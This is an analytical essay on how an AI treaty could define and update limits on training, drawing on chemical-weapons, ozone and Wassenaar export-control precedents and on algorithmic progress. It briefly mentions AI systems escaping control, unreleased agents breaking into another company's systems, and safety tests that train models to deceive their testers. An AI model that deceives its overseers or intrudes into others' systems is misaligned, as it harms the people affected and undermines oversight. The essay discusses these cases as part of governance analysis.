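In November 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time: several families of nerve agent, including the Novichok group. The change took effect for every party on 7 June 2020, 180 days after formal notice. Parliaments did not have to ratify it, but many states had copied the old list into their statutes or regulations. The OPCW found that states used at least four methods to put the schedules into national law: annexing them to a statute, annexing them to regulations, merging them into a national control list, and referring directly to the treaty's annex.

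By July 2025, five years after the change took effect, 82 states had either updated their laws or had no need to. Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had not acted or had not told the organisation what they had done. In the mainly Western group, 21 of 29 states were up to date, compared with 13 of 52 in Africa.

The British drafters combined two of these methods. Section 19 of the 1996 act refers to the treaty's Schedule 1 and prints a copy "for ease of reference". A minister can update the copy by order, much as under the nuclear test statute. Until the minister does so, the copy can differ from the treaty's list, so a chemist who checks only the printed copy might miss a new entry.

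An outdated list leaves only a limited gap in the law, because the general definition still applies. No Novichok agent was on Schedule 1 when one was used in the Salisbury attack in 2018, but the attack was still a use of chemical weapons under Article II, and the British act would cover it too. In a country that never updated its list, a laboratory might be able to make such an agent for research without a licence, but it could not lawfully make one to kill people. A statute that only banned AI training above a fixed numerical threshold would have no general definition to fall back on.

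### Quantities, intentions and AI

An AI treaty could follow the Convention's structure, with a broad definition to determine what is criminal and a narrower, measurable test to determine who must file reports and admit inspectors. EU law is already fairly close, since its systemic-risk category depends on a model's capability, which is presumed to be high enough above 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's drafters cite the American act because it is also a precedent for applying a treaty's duties to private companies.

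The purpose test itself transfers less well to AI. An inspector can sample a chemical tank, identify the contents and measure how much there is. The amount is often evidence of the purpose, since antidote research does not require a tonne of sarin. Training compute is much weaker evidence. A company might use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model for tutoring or for writing malicious software, and much of the code and data could be the same.

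Inspectors would find specialised training easier to judge. If the second company's post-training data consisted mostly of methods for making nerve agents, the purpose of the training would be fairly obvious to anyone who read a sample. A purpose test could therefore work for some post-training runs even if it failed for the large run that produced the original model.

A purpose test would also fail to cover developers who mean no harm. The Convention exempts peaceful purposes because a company that makes chlorine only for waterworks is not preparing an attack, even if its plant has an accident. Many people who want to limit AI training worry about systems that escape control even though their developers wanted a useful product. Under a rule modelled on Article II, these developers could truthfully claim a permitted purpose.

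Governments can also get rid of a chemical weapon once they find it. UK law counts a toxic chemical as destroyed when it is "permanently prevented from being used other than for permitted purposes". No government could do this to an AI model that people have already downloaded.

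## How the ozone treaty updates its list of banned substances

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have tightened their controls many times, often without any parliament having to ratify the change. By contrast, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added nothing to their list of the most dangerous chemicals between 1997 and 2019. An AI treaty with a numerical limit would need a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, but an American court ruling shows that such changes can be hard to carry into national law.

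### Adjustments and amendments

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has no general definition of a harmful chemical. It controls only the substances listed in its annexes and sets limits for them group by group, starting in Article 2A with CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. A company that invented a new ozone-destroying chemical could lawfully sell it until the parties listed it, whereas an unlisted poison can still be a chemical weapon.

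The limits apply to "production" and "consumption", which both have technical meanings. Production excludes whatever a country destroys or uses up in making other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A farmer who uses pesticide from an old stockpile therefore adds nothing to the country's consumption, because the chemical was already counted in the year it was made or imported.

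The parties change the limits or timetable for a listed substance through an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide. Originally, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users a strong position. A later amendment replaced that condition with a requirement for a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. If 150 countries voted and 110 of them were developing, an adjustment would need 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the rest.

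An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it (*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*). In December 1995, for example, the parties lowered a figure in the limit on HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The change was due to bind every party on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Proposals must also circulate six months before the meeting, so the process takes about a year.

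The ozone treaty's parties can vote to tighten limits on substances it already covers, but adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. If an AI treaty worked the same way, its parties could vote to lower a compute threshold, but a rule on a new kind of dangerous system would bind only the countries that ratified it.

### The methyl bromide case

Congress wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Act defines the protocol to include later adjustments, and amendments once they are in force, which makes it an updating reference. For methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, Congress later chose a fixed date. It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase out the gas on the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and no faster. Some other countries copy the protocol's text, and the copy doesn't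 change when the parties change the numbers. *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, 2023), for example, prints the protocol's articles, including the one that lets the parties make those changes.

Under the 1998 schedule, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" at whatever level the parties "decide to permit". In 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November, then met again in March 2004 and approved 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from stocks. The parties added that governments should take available stocks into account and keep critical uses as low as feasible.

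In December 2004 the EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without reducing it to account for the size of the existing stockpile, and it also let growers without a critical use draw on the stockpile. The agency wouldn't disclose the stockpile's size, but evidence suggested it was at least as large as the year's allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

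The federal appeals court in Washington first dismissed the case because it considered the risk to the group's members trivial. It changed its mind in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), after new evidence implied that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule. This part of the ruling could help people challenge a lax AI rule, since they would also be claiming a risk of harm, but they would need an expert who could credibly estimate that risk.

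NRDC mainly argued that the Clean Air Act allows exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the protocol, and that because the protocol leaves the size of the exemption to the parties' decisions, those decisions must limit what the EPA can allow. The court disagreed. Both sides accepted that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments, and the Act's definition of the protocol mentions only adjustments and amendments. Judge Randolph called the exemption an "agreement to agree". The treaty text contained no conditions on critical uses for the later decisions to interpret, so in his view the decisions filled gaps in the treaty and were political commitments.

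He also wanted to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He compared the case to a hypothetical treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law.

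The protocol bans all methyl bromide beyond what the parties permit, so the 7,659-tonne cap arguably comes from the treaty as well as from the later decision. Yet the court held that the EPA's rule broke no domestic law "even if inconsistent with those agreements". By that reasoning, the EPA could apparently have allowed 9,000 tonnes and no American court would have stopped it. Cotter (2008) argues that the ruling itself violates the separation of powers. This objection has some force, because Congress had ordered the EPA to stay within the protocol.

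Later courts could read the ruling narrowly. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, relied on the missing treaty language and left open whether an international tribunal's judgment could bind American courts. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), treats the constitutional remarks as dicta, meaning the decision didn't depend on them and they don't bind other courts. But the D.C. Circuit also rejected a challenge to the 2007 exemption, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

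### Congress acts first

In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed to an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. In December 2020, before the Senate approved the amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption from the 2011 to 2013 average by 2036. The Senate approved ratification by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022 and declared that the amendment was not self-executing. Senator Capito (2022), in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, stressed that ratification gave the EPA no new authority, because the statute already provided all it needed. She quoted the agency's finding that the statute and the amendment had nearly identical lists of HFCs.

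Because of this order of events, no American judge has to decide whether the amendment is domestic law. In *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond therefore expected the Senate vote to have little direct legal effect inside the country. But the statute has its own list and timetable. If the parties later speed up the cuts by adjustment, the United States will be bound under the treaty to make the faster cuts, but American companies probably won't have to comply with them until the EPA or Congress acts.

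### Can national law follow a limit that changes in days?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an emergency change to a training limit would take effect immediately and lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The ozone treaty has no procedure that fast, and each way of carrying such a change into national law raises a different objection.

An updating reference is the only method that needs no further national act. In the United States, it faces Judge Randolph's objection that foreign governments would be writing American law. Supporters can reply that Congress has accepted ozone adjustments this way since 1990 and can repeal the reference at any time. But the judge's reasoning could extend to adjustments, because they also change a treaty without the Senate's consent. Congress could answer the objection better by setting a range itself. If a statute allowed any limit between 10^22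 and 10^24 FLOP, the international body would only choose a figure within bounds that Congress had approved. In Britain, where courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, the objection is political.

A sudden change can also be unfair to developers. Suppose a developer has approval for a run of 10^24 FLOP on 160 H100 chips, which would take about 73 days on the assumptions in MIRI's draft. On day 40, the Director-General halves the limit. The developer has already used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the new limit allows. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful when they did them, so the US could punish the developer only for continuing the run after receiving notice of the change.

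Delegation leaves the formal decision to a national agency. The objection in American law is that Congress can't hand over its power without giving the agency some principle to follow. An instruction to match an international limit would probably satisfy that requirement, since courts have accepted much vaguer ones. Delay is a bigger problem. The EPA took nine months to turn the decision of March 2004 into a final rule, and a thirty-day change would have lapsed long before then. American agencies can skip public consultation in an emergency, but the methyl bromide case shows that an agency may also use its discretion to depart from what the parties agreed. Congress could set a deadline in the statute and let outsiders sue if the agency missed it.

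New legislation avoids the complaint about foreign lawmakers. Some judges would still ask whether Congress had the power to pass it, since Justice Scalia argued in the *Bond* poisoning case that a treaty can't give Congress powers it otherwise lacks. That question is fairly easy to answer for commercial AI training, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty. But Congress took four years to pass a statute on HFCs, and an AI developer could complete many training runs in that time.

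The most workable option for the United States is probably a statute like the one on HFCs. Congress would pass it before ratification, set a range for the limit, and require an agency to adopt changes within days. Companies would have one domestic rule to follow, and to overturn it, a court would have to find fault with a choice Congress had made.

### Trade limits and certified jurisdictions

Even a well-designed statute can't bind a country that stays out of the treaty. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans trade in controlled substances with such countries, unless a meeting of the parties finds that they comply with the controls anyway. According to the trade association GCCA's *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Kigali Amendment* (2022), ratification might spare American manufacturers some trade restrictions, although Congress had already passed its own limits.

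MIRI's draft is stricter and would let only parties to the agreement own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argue that a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

Excluding non-members does not address members whose national laws are too weak. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could make both bans a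 condition of certification. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) argues that a few major states could start the scheme and that their trade policies would then give others a reason to join.

The proposal borrows from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) notes that these bodies monitor whether jurisdictions adopt suitable rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Similar monitoring could catch national definitions of AI that drift from the international standard, which a treaty alone would miss. For example, the standard might add the compute used in an original training run to the compute used in later post-training, while one country counts each company's compute separately. Inspectors could then withhold that country's certificate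 until it changed its law.

The import ban would be difficult to apply. A laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a customs officer can't tell from a shipment of car parts whether their designer used an AI model from an uncertified country. The export ban looks more practical because chips are physical products and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Either ban would also be costly to impose on the United States or China. If neither joined, a group of smaller states would have to give up many of the best models or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a certified country could still train a dangerous model for its army.

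### A framework convention with later protocols

The Montreal Protocol grew out of a much vaguer treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and creates a regular conference of the parties, which then negotiates detailed protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention may be the most practical form for a global AI treaty. They want one that aims to include all states, unlike the Council of Europe convention.

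Their case is partly political. They fear that the United States and its allies will agree on one set of rules while China leads a coalition of developing countries with another. A broad text could bring both groups into one system, attracting poorer countries with a share of AI's benefits and covering safety in a separate protocol. Governments could also postpone precise definitions until they know more about what AI systems can do. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in a poor definition for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, who list nine possible protocols.

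The main objection to a framework convention is that adding detailed protocols can take years. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention, but Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that this was exceptional. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the detailed negotiations will probably be slow too. Meanwhile, some governments may treat the convention's vague duties as all they have to do.

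Villalobos and Maas respond with a hybrid convention. It would contain specific bans and verification where states already agree, and list the protocols they must still negotiate, possibly with deadlines. It could also make market access depend on compliance. This would remove some of the delay, but states would need to agree on which systems are too dangerous before they could write the bans. Villalobos and Maas see growing support for prohibiting some types of AI, such as advanced systems that plan over long periods, but governments have not yet agreed on a threshold for any of them.

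A definition of dangerous training set in a protocol would also bind only the states that ratified that protocol. A country could join the convention and take part in its meetings without ever accepting the definition. Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting a provisional limit in an annex to the convention, along with an adjustment rule like the ozone treaty's. States would then ratify the rule together with the first limit, and a two-thirds majority could lower the limit for all of them within about a year.

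## How a definition of intrusion software caught security researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Unlike the parties to the ozone treaty, its members can change their control lists only if they all agree, and the changes are not legally binding. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to their list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the United States tried to write the entry into its own rules, security researchers objected that it covered much of their work. A corrected American version did not take effect until March 2022.

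### A list with no legal force

The group replaced a Cold War export-control body in 1996. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's website, it has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and every EU country except Cyprus, and it normally makes decisions at a yearly meeting in December. The WTO describes these decisions as politically binding. The members keep one list of munitions and another of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They agree to require an export licence for everything on the lists, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one.

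A new entry has no effect in a member state until that state's law covers it, so the timing varies by country. New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) reports that Israel, which isn't a member, controls new items immediately because its law refers to the lists "as periodically updated". It also reports that South Africa's law referred to the 2010 lists, so although the country is a member, a new item had no effect there until the government changed the reference.

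### Spyware defined by what it does

The Arab Spring of 2011 showed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), campaigners pressed the British government to restrict the trade, and Britain and France then negotiated the new Wassenaar entry.

Under the agreed definition, intrusion software must be "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do one of two things:

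- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

The definition excludes a few kinds of software, including debuggers (which programmers use to find errors), copy protection, and programs that owners install to track lost devices. It doesn't mention who uses the software or why. Police spyware on a suspect's phone meets the definition, and so can a short program that a researcher writes to prove a phone has a security flaw.

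The negotiators anticipated part of this problem. They controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the toolkits that companies sell to intelligence agencies, but not the intrusion software itself. Wassenaar slides on a Singapore government website explain that controlling the software itself could have made any infected computer an export violation. A business traveller with a virus on her laptop might have needed a licence to take it abroad.

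The controls also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, and in export law technology includes technical know-how. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw could therefore need a licence even though the finished program did not. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, an American law website, that they meant to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems, not the tools of security researchers. Before any American rule existed, the website had warned that the wording might cover both. The campaign group Access Now blamed some of the later confusion on the way the list defines intrusion software separately from the items it controls.

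### The same words in Brussels and Washington

The EU adopted the entry about a year after the Wassenaar meeting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014* (2014) replaced the EU's whole dual-use list and took effect in every member state on 31 December 2014, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Intrusion software was one of about 400 changes, according to King's College London's *EU commission updates EU control list on dual-use items* (2014). The EU's list generally requires a licence only for exports to countries outside the Union, so a researcher in Berlin could still send a colleague in Paris the details of a flaw without one.

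On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal kept the wording of the agreed definition, and the drift came from the licensing policy that the Bureau attached to it. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The Bureau would have removed nearly all the usual exceptions, including the one for mass-market software, and could have demanded parts of a product's source code.

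It also planned to refuse licenses by default for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The 2013 entry mentions neither. Wassenaar leaves licensing to its members, so the United States was free to add this policy, but American companies would have faced a much stricter rule than the one agreed on by the 41 countries that were then members.

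The Bureau said that the entry covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to break into their own networks to find weaknesses, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It expected to soften the effect by granting some users broad licences. It also asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and conceded that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS".

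### What researchers and companies objected to

The Bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought the entries covered more than the negotiators had intended, licensing would burden legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported fears that the rule would stifle the international exchanges defenders need to combat new threats.

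Some companies objected to the Wassenaar wording as well as the American additions. Hinck reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security firms thought the definition could cover their protective products, because these also attach to a system and modify its code. Researchers worried that it could cover the programs they write to demonstrate flaws and the tools that search for flaws automatically. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raises the same concern about the tools criminals use to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Defenders in different countries share copies of these tools to shut the networks down.

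A researcher in Texas who found an unknown flaw, or zero-day, in a router made in Germany would probably have needed a licence to send the manufacturer a program that exploited it, with an explanation. The Bureau might well have refused because the flaw was a zero-day. American export rules don't apply to published information, so she could apparently have posted the same details online, where criminals could read them too. She could also have needed a licence to explain them to a German colleague in her own office, since the rules treat disclosure to a foreign national as an export.

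The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. The comments had persuaded officials that the agreed entry itself was a problem, so dropping the department's own additions would not be enough. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed from the Wassenaar list. That December, American negotiators failed to persuade the other members to accept narrower language. They needed every member's agreement, as Britain and France had in 2013, so any government content with the text could block a change.

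### The repair

The members agreed on new text in December 2017, after technical experts had joined the talks. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting security flaws, writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that she and another expert took part from June 2016, two and a half years after the members adopted the original entry.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists new notes to the entries on software and technology. The control on technology no longer applies to two activities:

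- vulnerability disclosure, meaning reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them
- cyber incident response, meaning sharing necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it

Another note exempts software that only delivers updates with the permission of a system's owner. The members also narrowed the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The American government dates this change to 2017, but the official summary for that year doesn't mention it, so the members may have agreed on it in 2016. They didn't change the definition of intrusion software, and Hinck doubted whether the exemptions would help legitimate security tools used for other purposes.

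The United States took nearly four more years to issue a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), dated 21 October, implements the 2017 text and lets companies export the listed items to most destinations without a licence. They still need one for embargoed countries, for many government users in a long list of other countries, and for some private users in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. The general permission also does not apply if an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. This condition adds a purpose test to a definition based on function, and is probably the clearest distinction between spyware sellers and penetration testers.

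The Bureau expected only about 170 extra licence applications a year. This time it received 12 comments. One company complained that it would have to check whether freelance researchers worked for a foreign government before it could talk to them. The Bureau kept that requirement because otherwise foreign governments could obtain the tools through intermediaries. Other commenters thought the exemptions were too narrow because researchers also share information that isn't tied to fixing a particular flaw. The Bureau replied in the final rule of May 2022, published on govinfo, that the controls did not cover many of these activities, and it promised guidance instead of changing the text.

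The American controls took effect on 7 March 2022, eight years and three months after the Wassenaar meeting of December 2013, whereas the EU took about one year.

### Was the definition to blame?

Campaigners against spyware had good reasons to support the 2013 entry. Privacy International, in a statement carried by IFEX, cautiously welcomed it as the first recognition that spying tools needed export controls. New America's *Stopping the Unlawful Trade of Surveillance Tech* (2014) called the additions historic steps. Supporters can fairly reply to the critics that its drafters deliberately left intrusion software itself out of the entry, and that the US government itself added the worst features of the American proposal, such as the presumption of refusal. The EU had put the same entry into force without those features.

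This defence is right about the licensing policy but weaker on the control over technology, because that control was in the agreed text and the members later had to amend it. Some supporters came to share the concern. EFF (2015), a digital rights organisation, published joint comments on the American proposal from groups including New America's Open Technology Institute, which had worked with Privacy International on export controls. According to Hinck, human rights and internet freedom groups united with industry against the proposal.

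Europe's experience doesn't show that the entry achieved its purpose either. Hinck notes that after the EU adopted the list, there were further revelations that European companies had sold surveillance toolkits to Middle Eastern dictators. A licensing rule prevents such a sale only if the government is willing to refuse the license.

### Exempting safety tests from an AI ban

A ban that defined dangerous AI by its function could cause the same problem. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive its testers, to find out whether their tests can detect the deception. A treaty that prohibited training any model to evade human oversight would cover that experiment, just as the 2013 entry covered the Texas researcher's explanation. A ban on models that can break into computers would also cover a model that a bank used to test its own network.

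A compute limit causes less difficulty, because most safety tests are small. Suppose a government institute wanted to know how dangerous the 400-billion-parameter example model would be without its safeguards, and trained it on 100 million tokens of harmful text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a fortieth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval, so the institute would not need one of the draft's exemptions for safety evaluations. Under a ban based on function, it would need an exemption for a run of any size.

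The 2017 exemptions show how hard it is to word an exemption. They protect people who share information to fix a flaw or deal with an incident. A similar AI exemption might cover a tester who reports a dangerous ability to the developer, but not a researcher who studies how deception arises in AI models generally, or who measures a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce. If the drafters instead exempted all "safety research", a company could call almost any training run safety research.

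The institute's experiment also produces a model without safeguards that someone could steal, a risk that reporting a software flaw mostly doesn't carry. An exemption for AI testing would therefore need conditions on size and security as well as on purpose. For instance, it could allow runs below 10^22 FLOP on computers with no internet connection, if the tester deleted the model afterwards.

Countries would also have less freedom to ignore a mistake in a binding treaty. The United States could leave the 2013 entry out of its law for eight years because Wassenaar imposes no legal duty. A party to a binding AI treaty would have to apply a rule it knew to be harmful, or breach the treaty, until the other parties agreed to amend the rule.

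Negotiators could find many of these mistakes earlier by publishing a draft national rule alongside the draft treaty and inviting comments on both. Wassenaar's members deliberate in confidence, so most researchers had no chance to object before the 2013 text was final. When the American government asked them in 2015, they identified the main problems within two months.

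## Whether training compute and release still mark the danger

Exempting the right tests from an AI law helps only if the law covers the right models. Most of the laws and drafts described so far identify models by how many operations the developer uses to train them, and many of their duties start when the developer releases the model. Both choices made sense in 2023. Since then, developers have found ways to improve models without larger training runs, and unreleased AI agents have broken into another company's systems.

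### Why count operations at all

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) defends compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. Compute can be predicted before a run starts, and outsiders can check it because cloud companies bill their customers by chip-hour. Large runs are also so expensive that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Researchers have estimated that Google spent between $70 million and $290 million developing Gemini Ultra.

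Compute also correlates with ability, at least among general-purpose models of similar age. As developers add compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, though its practical skills improve less evenly. During the development of GPT-3, early models could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, has in effect tested this relationship in reverse by estimating models' compute from their test scores. It uses this method when a developer doesn't publish enough detail to calculate the compute directly. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that the models' compute differed by a factor of about fifty. But Epoch calibrated the method only on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family,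 because less efficient models need more compute to reach the same score.

Training compute does not track danger in specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute to train than a large language model. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it looked for toxic molecules, and it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours. A threshold near 10^25 FLOP would have covered neither tool.

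Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a compute threshold as a filter. Crossing it should lead to tests and reports, and the test results should determine what happens next. But even a filter depends on honest figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own reports, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

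### How fast a threshold ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then assumed a simple relationship:

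capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in ability for each unit increase in ln(FLOP), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing small and large models within three Llama families, since Meta used the same training recipe throughout each family. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match last year's capability with about one-sixth of the compute, because ln(FLOP) could fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77.

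The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family implies a 4-fold improvement per year and another implies 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. A widely cited 2024 paper found that compute efficiency improved about 3-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a 16-fold or 60-fold yearly improvement, depending on how its author averaged the results. He expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year and a range from 2 to 50, though its writer admits that the guess might change from day to day. Much of the uncertainty comes from small samples.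 For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treating that one comparison as a monthly trend would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

The differences between these rates matter a great deal for a law with a fixed compute threshold. The table uses the example of an ability that required 10^26 FLOP when legislators chose the threshold.

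| Improvement per year | Where the rate comes from | FLOP needed three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The 2024 paper | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^23 |
| 20 times | MIRI | 1.25 × 10^22 |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023, just over three years ago. Even at the slowest of these rates, the sparse version of the example model would be about as capable as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods, although it takes only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 28 times less than the threshold.

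These rates mostly describe catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. A follower can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, but neither helps anyone reach a new level. A threshold meant to stop known dangerous abilities from spreading therefore probably becomes outdated sooner than one meant to stop the first superintelligence.

This partly eases the concern about MIRI's treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, but perhaps not enough. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal, and the draft's research restrictions could slow progress only from then on. If training efficiency improved 20-fold a year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 4 × 10^26. The limit was set below the leading models of 2025, but it could end up permitting models better than those.

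Gains from better algorithms may not continue at the same pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The paper also reports that the gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. If these findings are right, a cap on compute would also block some of the benefit of better algorithms, and the next few years may bring nothing comparable to the transformer. The evidence is thin, however, because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

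A legislature could index its threshold, as governments index pensions to prices. The law would then count "effective compute", meaning FLOP adjusted for improvements in algorithms since a base year. It would be difficult to agree on the rate of improvement. If algorithms were assumed to become 3 times more efficient each year, the threshold in unadjusted FLOP would be divided by 27 after three years. At 20 times a year, it would be divided by 8,000. A company whose model was covered only under the higher rate would probably go to court, where its expert witnesses could cite credible papers in support of a lower one.

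### Capable models below the threshold

Since 2025, lawmakers can no longer assume that each company's best model is also its largest. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out later and was clearly better. Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of normal progress among leading models.

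Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that is right and GPT-5 took less, both models fall below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 is twice the estimate, that model is above the threshold. A compute test does not work well as a filter when such an uncertain estimate is needed to determine whether it covers OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. The EU's threshold of 10^25 leaves a wider margin, since GPT-4.5 would fall below it only if the estimate were more than six times too high.

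OpenAI achieved this by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more compute on the first large training run than on post-training. The methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, raised post-training's share. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on the first run and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on the first run and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch expected the saving to be temporary because post-training was growing too fast to stay cheap, and it predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

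Distilling a larger model can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a copy of a model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need only 3.6 × 10^24. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for a frontier model.

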